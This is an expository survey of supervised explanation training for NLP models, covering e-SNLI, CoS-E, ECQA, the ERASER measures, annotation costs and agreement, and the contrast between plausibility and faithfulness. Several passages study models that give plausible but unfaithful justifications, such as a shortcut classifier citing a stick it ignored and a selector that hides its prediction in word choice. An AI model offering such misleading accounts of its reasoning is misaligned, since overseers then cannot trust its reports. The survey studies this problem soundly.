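# Models trained on example explanations to explain their decisions

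## Explanations as a training target

Some machine learning models output a reason along with each answer. A model that screens loan applications might output "reject" with the reason "insufficient salary", and a model that checks facts might output a verdict followed by a sentence about the evidence. One way to build such a model is to put explanations next to the correct answers in its training data, so that it learns to produce both. These are target explanations, and a model trained on them is a supervised explainer. An unsupervised explanation method has no example explanations to learn from, so it has to derive its explanations from the task labels, the model's outputs or the numbers the model computes internally.

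People want explanations for different purposes. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019), a proposal for teaching explanations to classifiers, distinguishes between loan applicants and engineers. Applicants want to know whether the decision was fair and what they could change, while engineers need to know whether the system works as intended. "Insufficient salary" may be enough for the applicant, but it helps the engineer only if the model really based its decision on salary. But a model can learn to say what a loan officer would say without deciding as a loan officer would.

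### Inputs, labels and explanations

In ordinary supervised learning, each training example pairs an input x, such as a loan application, with a label y, such as "reject". Training adjusts the model's parameters until the model assigns high probability to the right label for each input. Explanation training adds an explanation, e, to each example. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) describes e as the kind of data one would collect by asking a person "Why does data point x have label y?" This definition is loose, and probably has to be, because explanations vary so much. Hind and colleagues allow e to be text, an image, a video or a number, and they do not require it to mention anything in x. For example, a loan officer may judge that the information in an application is untrustworthy.

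Explanations can also be used in training as extra input for the model to read, or as a prior, which is a constraint on the parameter settings that training favours. Hase and Bansal discuss both uses at length, but a model learns to produce explanations only when the explanations are a training target.

In natural language inference, for example, a standard test of language understanding, the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds about 570,000 such pairs. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers add explanations to them. One pair, labeled "contradiction", has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking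 away, empty-handed". The table shows three forms an explanation of this label could take.

| Form | Explanation of the stick pair | What the model has to output |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight | "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed" | A yes or no for every input word |
| Reason code | Logical Structure Conflict | One entry from a fixed list |
| Free-text explanation | "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." | A sequence of words |

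The free-text explanation is in the annotator's own words, including the slightly odd grammar. The highlight is an illustration, but it follows Camburu and colleagues' rule that annotators mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradiction. The reason code comes from *LiTEx* (2025), which sorts e-SNLI explanations into eight types of reasoning. "Logical Structure Conflict" covers things that exclude each other, such as being tall and being short. One could argue for "Factual Knowledge" instead, since the annotator relies on the everyday fact that holding something takes a hand.

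These forms carry different information. The highlight leaves out the step about hands, and the reason code leaves out the stick. Free text can include both, because its writer may use words that don't appear in the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 explanation datasets, describes free text as more expressive than highlights and generally more readable. Highlights can also hide a disagreement. In an example from *LiTEx*, two annotators marked the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One meant that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other meant that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

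Such differences are common even among people who agree on the label. *LiTEx* covers 1,002 e-SNLI pairs with three human explanations each, and the explanations for 61.2% of the pairs fell under more than one type of reasoning. A model's explanation can therefore differ from the target explanation without being wrong.

### What training minimises

The basic objective adds a term for the explanation to the usual term for the label. Writing p for the probability that the model assigns, training minimises

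L = −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x, y)

over all the training examples. The label term is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The explanation term is small when the model, given the input and the label, puts a high probability on the explanation in the training data. Their sum is the negative logarithm of p(y, e | x), the probability that the model produces this label and this explanation together.

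The form of e determines how to compute the explanation term. For a reason code, the term uses only the probability of the correct entry in the list. For a highlight, a simple model assigns a probability to each input word and multiplies these probabilities. For a free-text explanation, the model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

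That sum can swamp the label term. Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.8 and each of the eleven words in the annotator's sentence a probability of 0.5. With natural logarithms, the label contributes about 0.22 to the loss and the explanation about 7.6. Camburu and colleagues met this imbalance and weighted the terms:

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_explanation

They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on their validation data. With the invented probabilities above, the explanation would still make up about 96% of the loss, even though the label has a weight of 0.6.

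At test time the model receives only x and outputs a label and an explanation. For a new pair of sentences, it writes the explanation word by word, and the result need not match anything in the training data. In the design just described, the part of the network that writes the explanation starts from the correct label during training and from the model's own predicted label at test time. If the model wrongly predicts "neutral" for the stick pair, the explanation will tend to support "neutral". Other designs generate the explanation first and predict the label from it, or generate the two together. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the probability formulas for each order.

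The objective compares the model's explanation only with the target, not with how the model arrived at y, so what a supervised explainer learns to express depends on where the targets came from.

### Where target explanations come from

Most example explanations come from people. Human annotation accounted for more than 90% of the collection efforts that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed in 2021. The e-SNLI annotators saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, and explained why the label was correct. They had no model to examine, so their explanations describe the scene in the text and cannot describe how any model processed it.

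A second model can write the target explanations instead. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), a large language model writes a rationale for each training input, and a smaller model trains on the labels and rationales with the loss L_label + λ L_rationale, where λ sets the weight of the rationales. A prefix on the input determines whether the smaller model outputs a label or a rationale. *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models* (2023) applies a similar method to offensive text. If no correct labels are available, the large model supplies them too, and the loss is an unweighted sum of the two terms. If correct labels are available, the method uses only the rationales for answers the large model got right, though a right answer can still come with a poor rationale. The smaller model also still learns another system's justifications, much as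 it would learn a person's.

Researchers can also measure the model they want to explain and turn the results into targets. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, hold one model M fixed and pose a question q about it, such as whether its answer would change if certain words were missing. They answer the question by experiment: delete the words, run M again and record the output. A second model, often a copy of M, then learns to predict the recorded result. If T(M, q) stands for that result, training minimises the average of

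−log p(e = T(M, q) | q)

over many questions. For the stick pair, the experiment might delete "holds a stick" from the premise, and the target would state whether the label changed and to what. Here e is a claim about the model, which neither the e-SNLI sentences nor the large model's rationales are. It is only as good as the experiment behind it, though. Sun notes that deleting words can leave an input unlike anything the model met in training, and that such a test captures only one kind of dependence.

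### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either one without the other.

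SNLI contains shortcuts. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, which ought to make the task impossible. It labeled 69% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Some words in the hypothesis almost determine the label. When "empty" appeared, the label was "contradiction" 93% of the time, though this is based on only 28 occurrences. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) also lists "empty" among the 50 words most strongly associated with that label.

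Suppose a supervised explainer has picked up this shortcut and treats "empty-handed" in the same way. It labels the stick pair "contradiction" because of that word, and would do so with any premise. It then outputs the annotator's sentence about sticks and hands. That sentence is plausible and correctly justifies the label, but it is unfaithful because the stick had no effect on the label. A faithful explanation would be that the hypothesis contains "empty-handed" and that such hypotheses are usually contradictions, but few readers would accept that as a reason why the two sentences conflict.

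Camburu and colleagues trained networks on hypotheses alone. On the first 100 test pairs, these networks got 66 labels right but fewer than 7 explanations, even with partial credit. The researchers conclude that shortcuts are far less useful for explanations than for labels, which seems right. But in a full model, the part that writes explanations has access to the premise whether or not the label depends on it. A good explanation is therefore evidence that this part used the premise, but the label may still rest on the hypothesis alone.

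Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when a text generator learns from written explanations, plausibility is the main property of the explanations it produces, and nothing guarantees that they are faithful. They consider this combination dangerous because a judge who reads a convincing explanation of a prediction about reoffending may take it for the model's actual reasoning. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

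Human readers cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need the explanation if they already understood the model. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg say, nobody can obtain training examples of faithful explanations. Li and colleagues partly avoid this problem by taking their examples from experiments on the model instead of from anyone's judgement of it. For the shortcut model, deleting "holds a stick" would leave the label unchanged, and the target explanation would include that result. They avoid the problem only partly because any explanation short enough to read is an approximation that loses some of what the model computed. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs.

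### Explaining without target explanations

Unsupervised methods derive explanations from the model or the task. Some score each input word by its influence on the output. The simplest of these deletes or masks a word and measures how much the model's output changes. Sun surveys others that use gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent a word) or fit a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input. A second group learns to select a short passage using only task labels. A selector picks some words, a classifier predicts the label from those words alone, and training penalises both wrong labels and long selections. A third approach is to prompt a language model for an explanation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) uses a prompt that shows the model some worked e-SNLI examples and asks for an explanation and a judgement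 for a new pair. This method is a borderline case because the prompt contains example explanations but the model's parameters do not change. Li and colleagues warn that explanations obtained by prompting are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the answer.

Supervised explainers and unsupervised methods differ in readability, faithfulness, cost and coverage. Readability is how easily the intended reader can understand an explanation. A sentence about sticks and hands is easier to read than fourteen words with a score on each, but it can be easy to read without being convincing. Word scores have a more direct claim to faithfulness because they come from the model's own behaviour, but that claim needs testing as much as any other.

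The methods require work at different times. A supervised explainer needs target explanations before training, but afterward it generates explanations as part of its output. Scoring words by deletion needs no annotators, but for the stick pair it means running the model fourteen more times, once for each word. The methods also differ in coverage, the range of models, inputs and reasons they can handle. Word scoring usually works on an existing model without retraining, but it can only point to words in the input, which don't include "hands". A model that picks reason codes can give a reason that appears nowhere in the input, if that reason is on its list.

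## What annotators supply and how it is collected

People supply the reasons on a model's list. What annotators do, and how well they can do it, depends on the form of the explanation.

### The annotator's task

In the datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed, highlights range from single words to whole paragraphs. The instructions also differ, most importantly in whether they ask annotators to mark all the evidence or just enough of it. If a film review contains the word "great" twice, marking it once is a valid explanation. But a model trained on such highlights learns to leave evidence out, and a model that marks both words scores lower when a test compares its highlights with the annotator's.

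Some labels cannot be explained well by highlighting words. When a comment is labeled as containing no personal attack, there are no words to highlight as the reason. Neutral pairs in e-SNLI have a similar problem. In one pair, the premise is "A shirtless man wearing white shorts", and in the hypothesis he is running on the sidewalk. The annotator highlighted the words about running on the sidewalk, but those words alone do not show that the premise neither confirms nor rules out the hypothesis. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers to check whether highlighting can explain a label at all.

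For reason codes, most of the effort goes into drawing up the list and teaching annotators to tell the codes apart. *HKJudge* (2026), a corpus of Hong Kong court judgments, illustrates the training involved, although its labels state the role of each sentence in a judgment and do not explain a model's decisions. Ten graduate students of legal linguistics labeled about 290,000 sentences between October 2025 and May 2026. They labeled a tenth of the material more than once, and their agreement on that portion reached a kappa of 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even after many rounds of training, the students had trouble distinguishing admissions from assertions, and they took borderline cases to senior experts.

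To supply concept labels, annotators answer the same questions about every input, such as whether the bird in a photograph has a red wing. Most people can do this for birds, but not for X-rays. Labeling 1,000 photographs for 50 concepts takes 50,000 answers. Annotators do not explain why a red wing matters, so the model has to learn from the final labels how the concepts relate to the answer.

Free text demands the most of annotators, who have to understand the task, find the step that connects the input to the label and put it into words. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend teaching and testing annotators on the task itself before asking for explanations. They point to VCR, a dataset of questions about images, whose creators made crowd workers pass an exam and sent them feedback every 48 hours. Its explanations average 16 words, and almost every one is unique. But even well-trained people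 may struggle to explain judgements about whether someone is lying or will reoffend.

### Time and money

*ER-Test* (2022) timed 178 crowd workers on 200 sentences from film reviews. Deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative took 141 seconds on average, marking the words that supported a given label took 110, and doing both took 263. These times are long for single sentences, so the ratio is probably more informative than the seconds. Doing both tasks took nearly twice as long as labeling alone. *LEAN-LIFE* (2020), a tool for collecting labels together with explanations, also found that labeling and explaining took about twice as long as labeling alone. However, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which explanations added little effort on some tasks. That is plausible where annotators have to find the evidence anyway to choose a label.

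The cost of annotation rises steeply with the length of the document and the expertise required. DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in whole documents. Annotators for *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025) drew trees connecting the evidence in a case to the facts it is meant to prove. For *PLawBench* (2026), which is a test of legal skills and not a training set, 39 legal experts wrote questions and reference answers.

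| Work | Annotators | Time per item | Pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence in a film review (DeYoung and colleagues) | Fluent English speakers | 5 minutes | About $0.70 |
| All evidence in a Wikipedia article (DeYoung and colleagues) | Crowd workers | 21 minutes | $1.50 |
| All evidence in a report of a clinical trial (DeYoung and colleagues) | Medical professionals | 31 minutes | $13 |
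| Tree of evidence for a legal case (*A Law Reasoning Benchmark*) | Trained annotators and reviewers | 55 minutes, plus 20 to verify | About $9.40 |
| Legal question with reference answer (*PLawBench*) | Lawyers and doctoral students | 3 hours | Over 100 yuan |

The pay for a film review is based on an hourly rate of $8.50, and the figure for the legal trees on a total of $4,246.90 for 566 hours of work. The crowd workers earned little more than $4 an hour because DeYoung and colleagues had underestimated how long the job would take. At $13 an item, explanations for a dataset the size of e-SNLI would cost more than $7 million.

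Writing short free-text explanations can take less time than highlighting long documents. In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a project on judging the quality of explanations, trained annotators generally kept to five minutes per instance and needed about 37 hours for 440 instances, excluding the time spent training them and reviewing their work.

### Collecting e-SNLI

e-SNLI is the largest dataset in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review. Camburu and colleagues recruited 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. With the correct label in view, each worker first highlighted the words that seemed essential to it, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words in the same spelling. Requiring all of them might have led to ungrammatical sentences. The explanation also had to contain words that the worker had not highlighted, because a correct explanation has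 to connect the highlighted ones. In the stick pair, "implies using hands" makes the connection.

The web page rejected explanations that had fewer than three words or were copies of either sentence. Camburu and colleagues also asked for explanations that make sense on their own, preferring "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women." Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against treating a choice like this as a requirement for explanations in general. Other rules depended on the label.

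| Label | Where the worker had to highlight | What the explanation had to cover | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that is not in the premise | 19.55% |
| Neutral | Only words in the hypothesis | At least one reason | 7.26% |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence | At least one reason | 9.38% |

Automatic checks cannot determine whether a sentence explains anything. Some workers just filled in a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed 56 such templates and searched the whole dataset for explanations fewer than ten edits away from one. They sent the matches, 11% of the total, back for new explanations. To measure quality, they graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and gave partial credit, so an explanation with one of two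 required arguments scored half. The final error rate was 9.62%.

Entailment was the hardest label to explain, and Camburu and colleagues give two reasons. Workers had an incentive to keep their answers short, so they often gave one argument where the pair needed several. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis is also little more than a shortened premise. If the premise were "Two dogs run through deep snow" and the hypothesis "Dogs run through snow", a worker could hardly do more than repeat the premise. The table suggests a third reason. One argument was enough for full marks on a contradiction, but an entailment explanation had to cover everything new in the hypothesis. Some of the gap between 19.55% and 9.38% therefore comes from a stricter standard rather than worse writing.

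Models learn these defects from the explanations they are trained on. Training pushes a model to end its explanation where the annotator stopped, so a model trained on partial explanations learns to stop after the first argument. When explanations follow a template, a model that has learned the template can predict most of the remaining words by copying the input, without finding any reason for the label.

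Re-annotation did not remove all the patterns. In later work, Camburu and colleagues found that e-SNLI explanations still largely follow 28 templates, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. They regard this as a natural consequence of the task. Wiegreffe and Marasović mostly agree, and suggest that if people explain a task in a structured way, researchers should build that structure into the annotation. That seems reasonable, since "a pickup is another form of truck" is informative. But each template belongs to one label, and the wording of an explanation tends to reveal the label. A classifier that read only the explanations predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. A model can thus learn to produce the typical wording of a contradiction explanation without first finding what conflicts in the sentence pair.

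### CoS-E and ECQA

Looser rules produced much worse explanations in another well-known dataset, CoS-E. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a collection of explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The larger version covers 10,962 questions. As with e-SNLI, crowd workers saw the correct answer, highlighted words and then wrote an explanation. They had to highlight at least one word of the question and write at least four words that did not merely copy the question or an answer. Only one person explained each question, and the same rules applied to every kind of question.

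Wiegreffe and Marasović list uninformative explanations that the check failed to stop. "Rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, has exactly the four words the check required and is given as the explanation for 529 different answers. They suspect that a single annotator wrote all of these. "Health complications" appears 134 times, although it has only two words, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. Together these make up about 11% of the larger version of the dataset. A model trained on them learns that a stock phrase is an acceptable explanation for almost any answer.

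Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that many explanations are noisy, but consider them good enough to train a language model whose explanations help a second model answer the questions. But an explanation can help the second model without explaining much. In the first version of CoS-E, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) classified all 1,221 explanations in the larger version's development set by hand and found that 88.45% added no background knowledge. About half of those revealed the answer. For example, the explanation for a question about where to find a cheap book is "discount shop retail shop".

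In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) collected new explanations for the same 10,962 questions. They hired a private firm with its own annotators and a separate quality-control team. For each question, an annotator wrote short facts that support the correct answer and facts that rule out each of the four wrong ones, then combined them into a paragraph. Explanations in the resulting dataset, ECQA, average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 in CoS-E.

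For a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, the correct answer is "air" and the CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA explanation describes a frisbee as a disc made for skimming through the air, and adds that it can be in a park at any time but gets onto a roof or into a tree only after play. Three judges compared 100 such pairs and preferred ECQA 92.33% of the time. Length may have swayed the judges, but Sun and colleagues asked raters specifically about background knowledge. In a sample of 120 questions, the raters found it in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations.

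In ECQA, ruling out wrong answers was harder than supporting right ones. Judges gave full marks to 83.33% of the sets of supporting facts but only 66.67% of the sets of opposing facts. Sun and colleagues noticed that every ECQA explanation begins with the correct answer, so a model that reads the explanations can pick whichever option is mentioned first and ignore the reasoning. Shuffling the sentences in each explanation removes this shortcut.

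Aggarwal and colleagues gave all questions on the same concept to one annotator, which sped up the work and prevented contradictory facts. But Wiegreffe and Marasović cite evidence that when a few people write most of a dataset, models pick up those people's habits. This could also happen to models trained on e-SNLI. Its workers wrote 86 explanations each on average, but the standard deviation was 403, so a few workers must have written far more.

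### Several good reasons for one answer

The variety that *LiTEx* found among human explanations also affects training. *LIREx* (Zhao and Vydiswaran, 2020) gives the example of a man who stands on his motorbike in the premise and sits in a car in the hypothesis. One could explain the contradiction by saying that he cannot stand and sit at the same time, or that a motorbike is not a car. Both explanations are correct, but e-SNLI has only one for each training pair, and the loss trains the model to treat any other as less probable.

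Suppose half the annotators would mention the man's posture and half the vehicle. Over many similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the model gives each kind of explanation about half the probability. Chance or small differences in wording may then determine which one it writes for a particular pair, even if the label depended entirely on the vehicle. Zhao and Vydiswaran address this by giving the generator a highlight as input, so that marking "car" leads to the explanation about the vehicle.

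Such variety makes agreement on free text hard to measure. Camburu and colleagues compared different annotators' explanations of the same pairs using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared word sequences, and got 22.51. One of their models scored 22.40 against the same human explanations, even though only about a third of its explanations were correct in the cases it labeled correctly. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable here and used human grading instead. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest reporting agreement together with plausibility. If people find two different explanations convincing, low agreement reflects variety rather than poor work, and the dataset should include both.

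Highlights are easier to compare because everyone chooses from the same words. DeYoung and colleagues report kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for six datasets, with e-SNLI at 0.74. But for e-SNLI they compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes that annotator's own, which raises the score. *Learning to Explain* (2026) measures agreement on three tasks with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.84 for film reviews, where words like "terrible" stand out, 0.64 for grammar and 0.46 for hate speech. The tasks are not quite comparable, because for film reviews and grammar people checked highlights that a language model had proposed, and it is easier to agree on a proposal than to choose the same words independently.

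The low figure for hate speech may have causes other than careless work. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite studies in which annotators' demographic traits predicted their annotations, and others in which annotators too often judged African American English offensive. If a dataset keeps only the majority's highlights, a model trained on it learns what the majority found offensive but not where other annotators disagreed.

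### Reasons written after the label

The annotators of e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA explained answers that somebody else had chosen, which assumes that they believed those answers. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that people often disagree about labels in natural language inference, and that an annotator who doubts a label can only hypothesize or guess. They would prefer the same person to choose the label and explain it, or at least for the annotator to be asked whether the label seems right. ECQA's annotators could express some doubt, and they marked 32 questions as ambiguous.

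No e-SNLI worker was asked to say that a label was wrong, so a model trained on the workers' explanations had few examples that didn't support the label. This helps explain why a model's explanation tends to support even a wrong label, as with the stick pair. Zhao and Vydiswaran give the example of a man playing the drums, with the hypothesis that he is playing a musical instrument. Given the correct label, "entailment", a generator wrote that drums are a musical instrument. Given "contradiction", it wrote "A man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument", which has the right form for its label but is false.

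### Experts in medicine and law

DeYoung and colleagues had only one medical professional mark each trial report because they expected experts to agree. Recent datasets give reasons to check. For *DDX-TRACE* (2026), physicians corrected drafts of the steps that lead to a diagnosis and judged how important each step was. They supplied 430 annotations for 211 cases. They agreed on a step's importance 75.2% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.360. The formula is

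kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so chance alone would have produced agreement about 61% of the time, presumably because one rating was much more common than the others. On how rare a case was, kappa fell to 0.187. A model trained on one physician's view of which steps matter would partly be learning that physician's opinion.

Agreement was higher for *MedPRMBench* (2026), in which physicians looked for errors in written chains of medical reasoning. Two physicians independently reviewed each of 1,000 candidates and reached a kappa of 0.691 on which steps were wrong. However, both saw the same suggested error labels, and a suggestion stood unless a physician corrected it. Some of the agreement may therefore come from both physicians accepting the same suggestions. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommended in 2021 that annotators edit explanations instead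 of writing them from scratch, partly to reduce the quirks of individual writers. Editing saves experts' time, but it can hide how differently they would have explained the case themselves.

Medical highlights vary in completeness. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) has a dataset in which medical professionals marked the passages that support each ICD code, the standard code a hospital assigns to a diagnosis. Each document has an average of 35.94 marked passages for 14.82 codes, or about 2.4 per code. An earlier dataset, MDACE, averages 14.10 passages for 11.57 codes, or about 1.2 per code. A model trained on MDACE would learn to stop at the first piece of evidence, much like one trained on partial e-SNLI explanations.

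*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) uses a much larger set of 99,125 highlights from 89,718 cancer reports. During routine quality control, specialists who disagreed with a system's top-ranked diagnosis marked the text that supported the one they considered correct. This is a cheap way to get expert explanations, but it covers only cases where the specialist disagreed with the system.

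Legal explanations are longer and harder to compare. For *PROSLEX* (2026), two legal experts explained which sections of the Indian Penal Code apply to a case. The dataset covers seven sections, with 150 to 307 documents for each. *PROSLEX* measures agreement with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Like BLEU, it gives a low score when two lawyers make the same point in different words. *A Law Reasoning Benchmark* reports correlations above 0.93 between annotators, but they had first trained in a common format and worked on five practice cases. The format was simple enough for amateurs to learn, so the correlations may reflect shared instructions more than legal judgement.

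*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that many legal annotation studies use a single annotator or do not report agreement between annotators. It traces disagreement to the annotators, the guidelines and the legal concepts. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce disagreement from the first two sources but can do little about the third. *PLawBench* puts sound analysis ahead of having several people label the same item, because legal questions often have no single correct answer.

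## Learning to highlight the evidence in an input

Highlights allow a fairly direct comparison between supervised and unsupervised training because the same network can learn to highlight either way with only a change to the loss.

### Selecting words without target explanations

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector together with a classifier that sees only the selected words. If z_t is 1 when the selector keeps word t and 0 when it drops it, the cost of a selection is

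cost = (prediction − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The squared error is small when the kept words are enough to predict the label. The λ₁ term counts the kept words, so it favours short highlights. The λ₂ term counts the boundaries between kept and dropped words, so it favours phrases over scattered words.

The selector outputs probabilities, and training minimises the average loss over all the selections it might make. A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, so Lei and colleagues sample a few and adjust the selector to make those with lower loss more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it can be unstable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained a version of this design on sentences from film reviews with five random seeds. Its label-prediction score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 across seeds. They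 also found that the selector tended to end up keeping either the whole text or none of it.

When training works, the highlights can be good. Lei and colleagues used beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the words it kept came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. This measure is lenient because it counts any word from the right sentence and doesn't penalize omissions. Lei and colleagues also had to train on a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated, because a beer that looks good usually gets a high rating for smell too, which makes words about smell useful for predicting the rating for appearance.

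Correlated ratings are one reason a selector may keep words that no person would choose. Another reason would remain even with better data. In the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb.", labeled "positive", a person might highlight "the acting is superb". Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ for the beer reviews. At that ratio, the penalty for the person's highlight is 4λ₁ for its four words plus 4λ₁ for its two boundaries, or 8λ₁ in total.

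Now suppose the selector determines whether a sentence is positive, then keeps only the word "The" if it is and only the full stop if it isn't. The classifier soon learns what each means, and its predictions are just as accurate. The penalty for keeping "The" is only 3λ₁, for one word and one boundary, so this code scores better on the objective than the person's highlight. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues more generally that a sufficiently powerful selector can make the prediction and encode it in its choice of words. The highlight is then faithful to the classifier, which used only "The", but it doesn't explain how the selector made the decision.

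### A loss for every word

With human highlights in the training data, the selector can learn from them directly. Let h_t be 1 if the annotator highlighted word t and 0 otherwise, and let p_t be the probability the model gives to highlighting it. The per-word loss is

L_highlight = −Σ [h_t log p_t + (1 − h_t) log(1 − p_t)]

A highlighted word contributes −log p_t, and any other word contributes −log(1 − p_t). The table shows these values for the film sentence, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

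| Word | Annotator's highlight | Model's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| plot | 0 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| is | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| thin | 0 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| but | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| the | 1 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| acting | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| is | 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| superb | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| . | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The total is about 4.0, and three words account for three quarters of it. Training will lower the probability of "thin" and raise those of the second "the" and the second "is". The change to "thin" teaches the model something about evidence, because that word counts against a positive label. The other two changes teach it only that this annotator marks whole phrases, but the loss treats all three errors the same way.

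This loss does rule out the code, since keeping only "The" would be wrong on five of the ten words. But annotators usually leave most words unmarked, so a model can still get a fairly low loss by giving every word a low probability of being marked. *Learning to Explain* counters this by multiplying each word's loss by (1 − q)², where q is the probability the model gives to the correct decision for that word. A word with a q of 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while a word with a q of 0.4 keeps 36%.

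### ERASER and its measures

To compare a model's highlight with an annotator's, one first has to turn the probabilities into a selection. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model in the table highlights "thin", "acting" and "superb". Two of these three words are in the annotator's highlight, so precision is 2/3. The annotator marked four words and the model found two of them, so recall is 1/2. The F1 score combines the two:

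F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark applies this score to seven datasets. They include e-SNLI, CoS-E and a set of long film reviews. In FEVER, the model checks a claim against a document, and in MultiRC it judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and Evidence Inference has questions about the results of clinical trials. The average input is 16 tokens (words or parts of words) long in e-SNLI and 4,761 in Evidence Inference.

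ERASER also scores whole spans, using a measure called IOU F1. It divides the number of words that two spans share by the number in at least one of them, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. "Acting is superb" would match the annotator's phrase, with a result of 3/4. The model in the table picked "acting" and "superb" as separate words, which score 1/4 each, so its IOU F1 is zero. For methods that score words without selecting any, ERASER measures how well the scores rank highlighted words above the rest.

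All of these are measures of plausibility. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues propose two others:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without the highlight)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | the highlight alone)

Here y is the label the model predicted. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full sentence, 0.30 without the highlight and 0.85 for the highlight alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A highlight the model relied on should have high comprehensiveness and near-zero sufficiency.

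One method can give more plausible highlights while another gives more faithful ones. On MultiRC, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which set how much each word contributes when a network combines information from the words, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. Attention agreed slightly better with human highlights, scoring 0.244 for its ranking of words against 0.208 for LIME. But on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, LIME scored 0.213 and attention only 0.036, little more than the 0.029 for words ranked at random.

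### Overlap with human highlights

DeYoung and colleagues also trained the selector and classifier of Lei and colleagues with and without the per-word loss. On e-SNLI, training on human highlights raised F1 from 0.38 to 0.69. On film reviews, F1 fell from 0.32 to 0.29, although IOU F1 improved. Both versions scored zero on the two datasets with the longest texts. The version trained without human highlights also scored zero on FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, and DeYoung and colleagues report that its training broke down on the last two. Those zeros are evidence more about reinforcement learning than about the value of human highlights.

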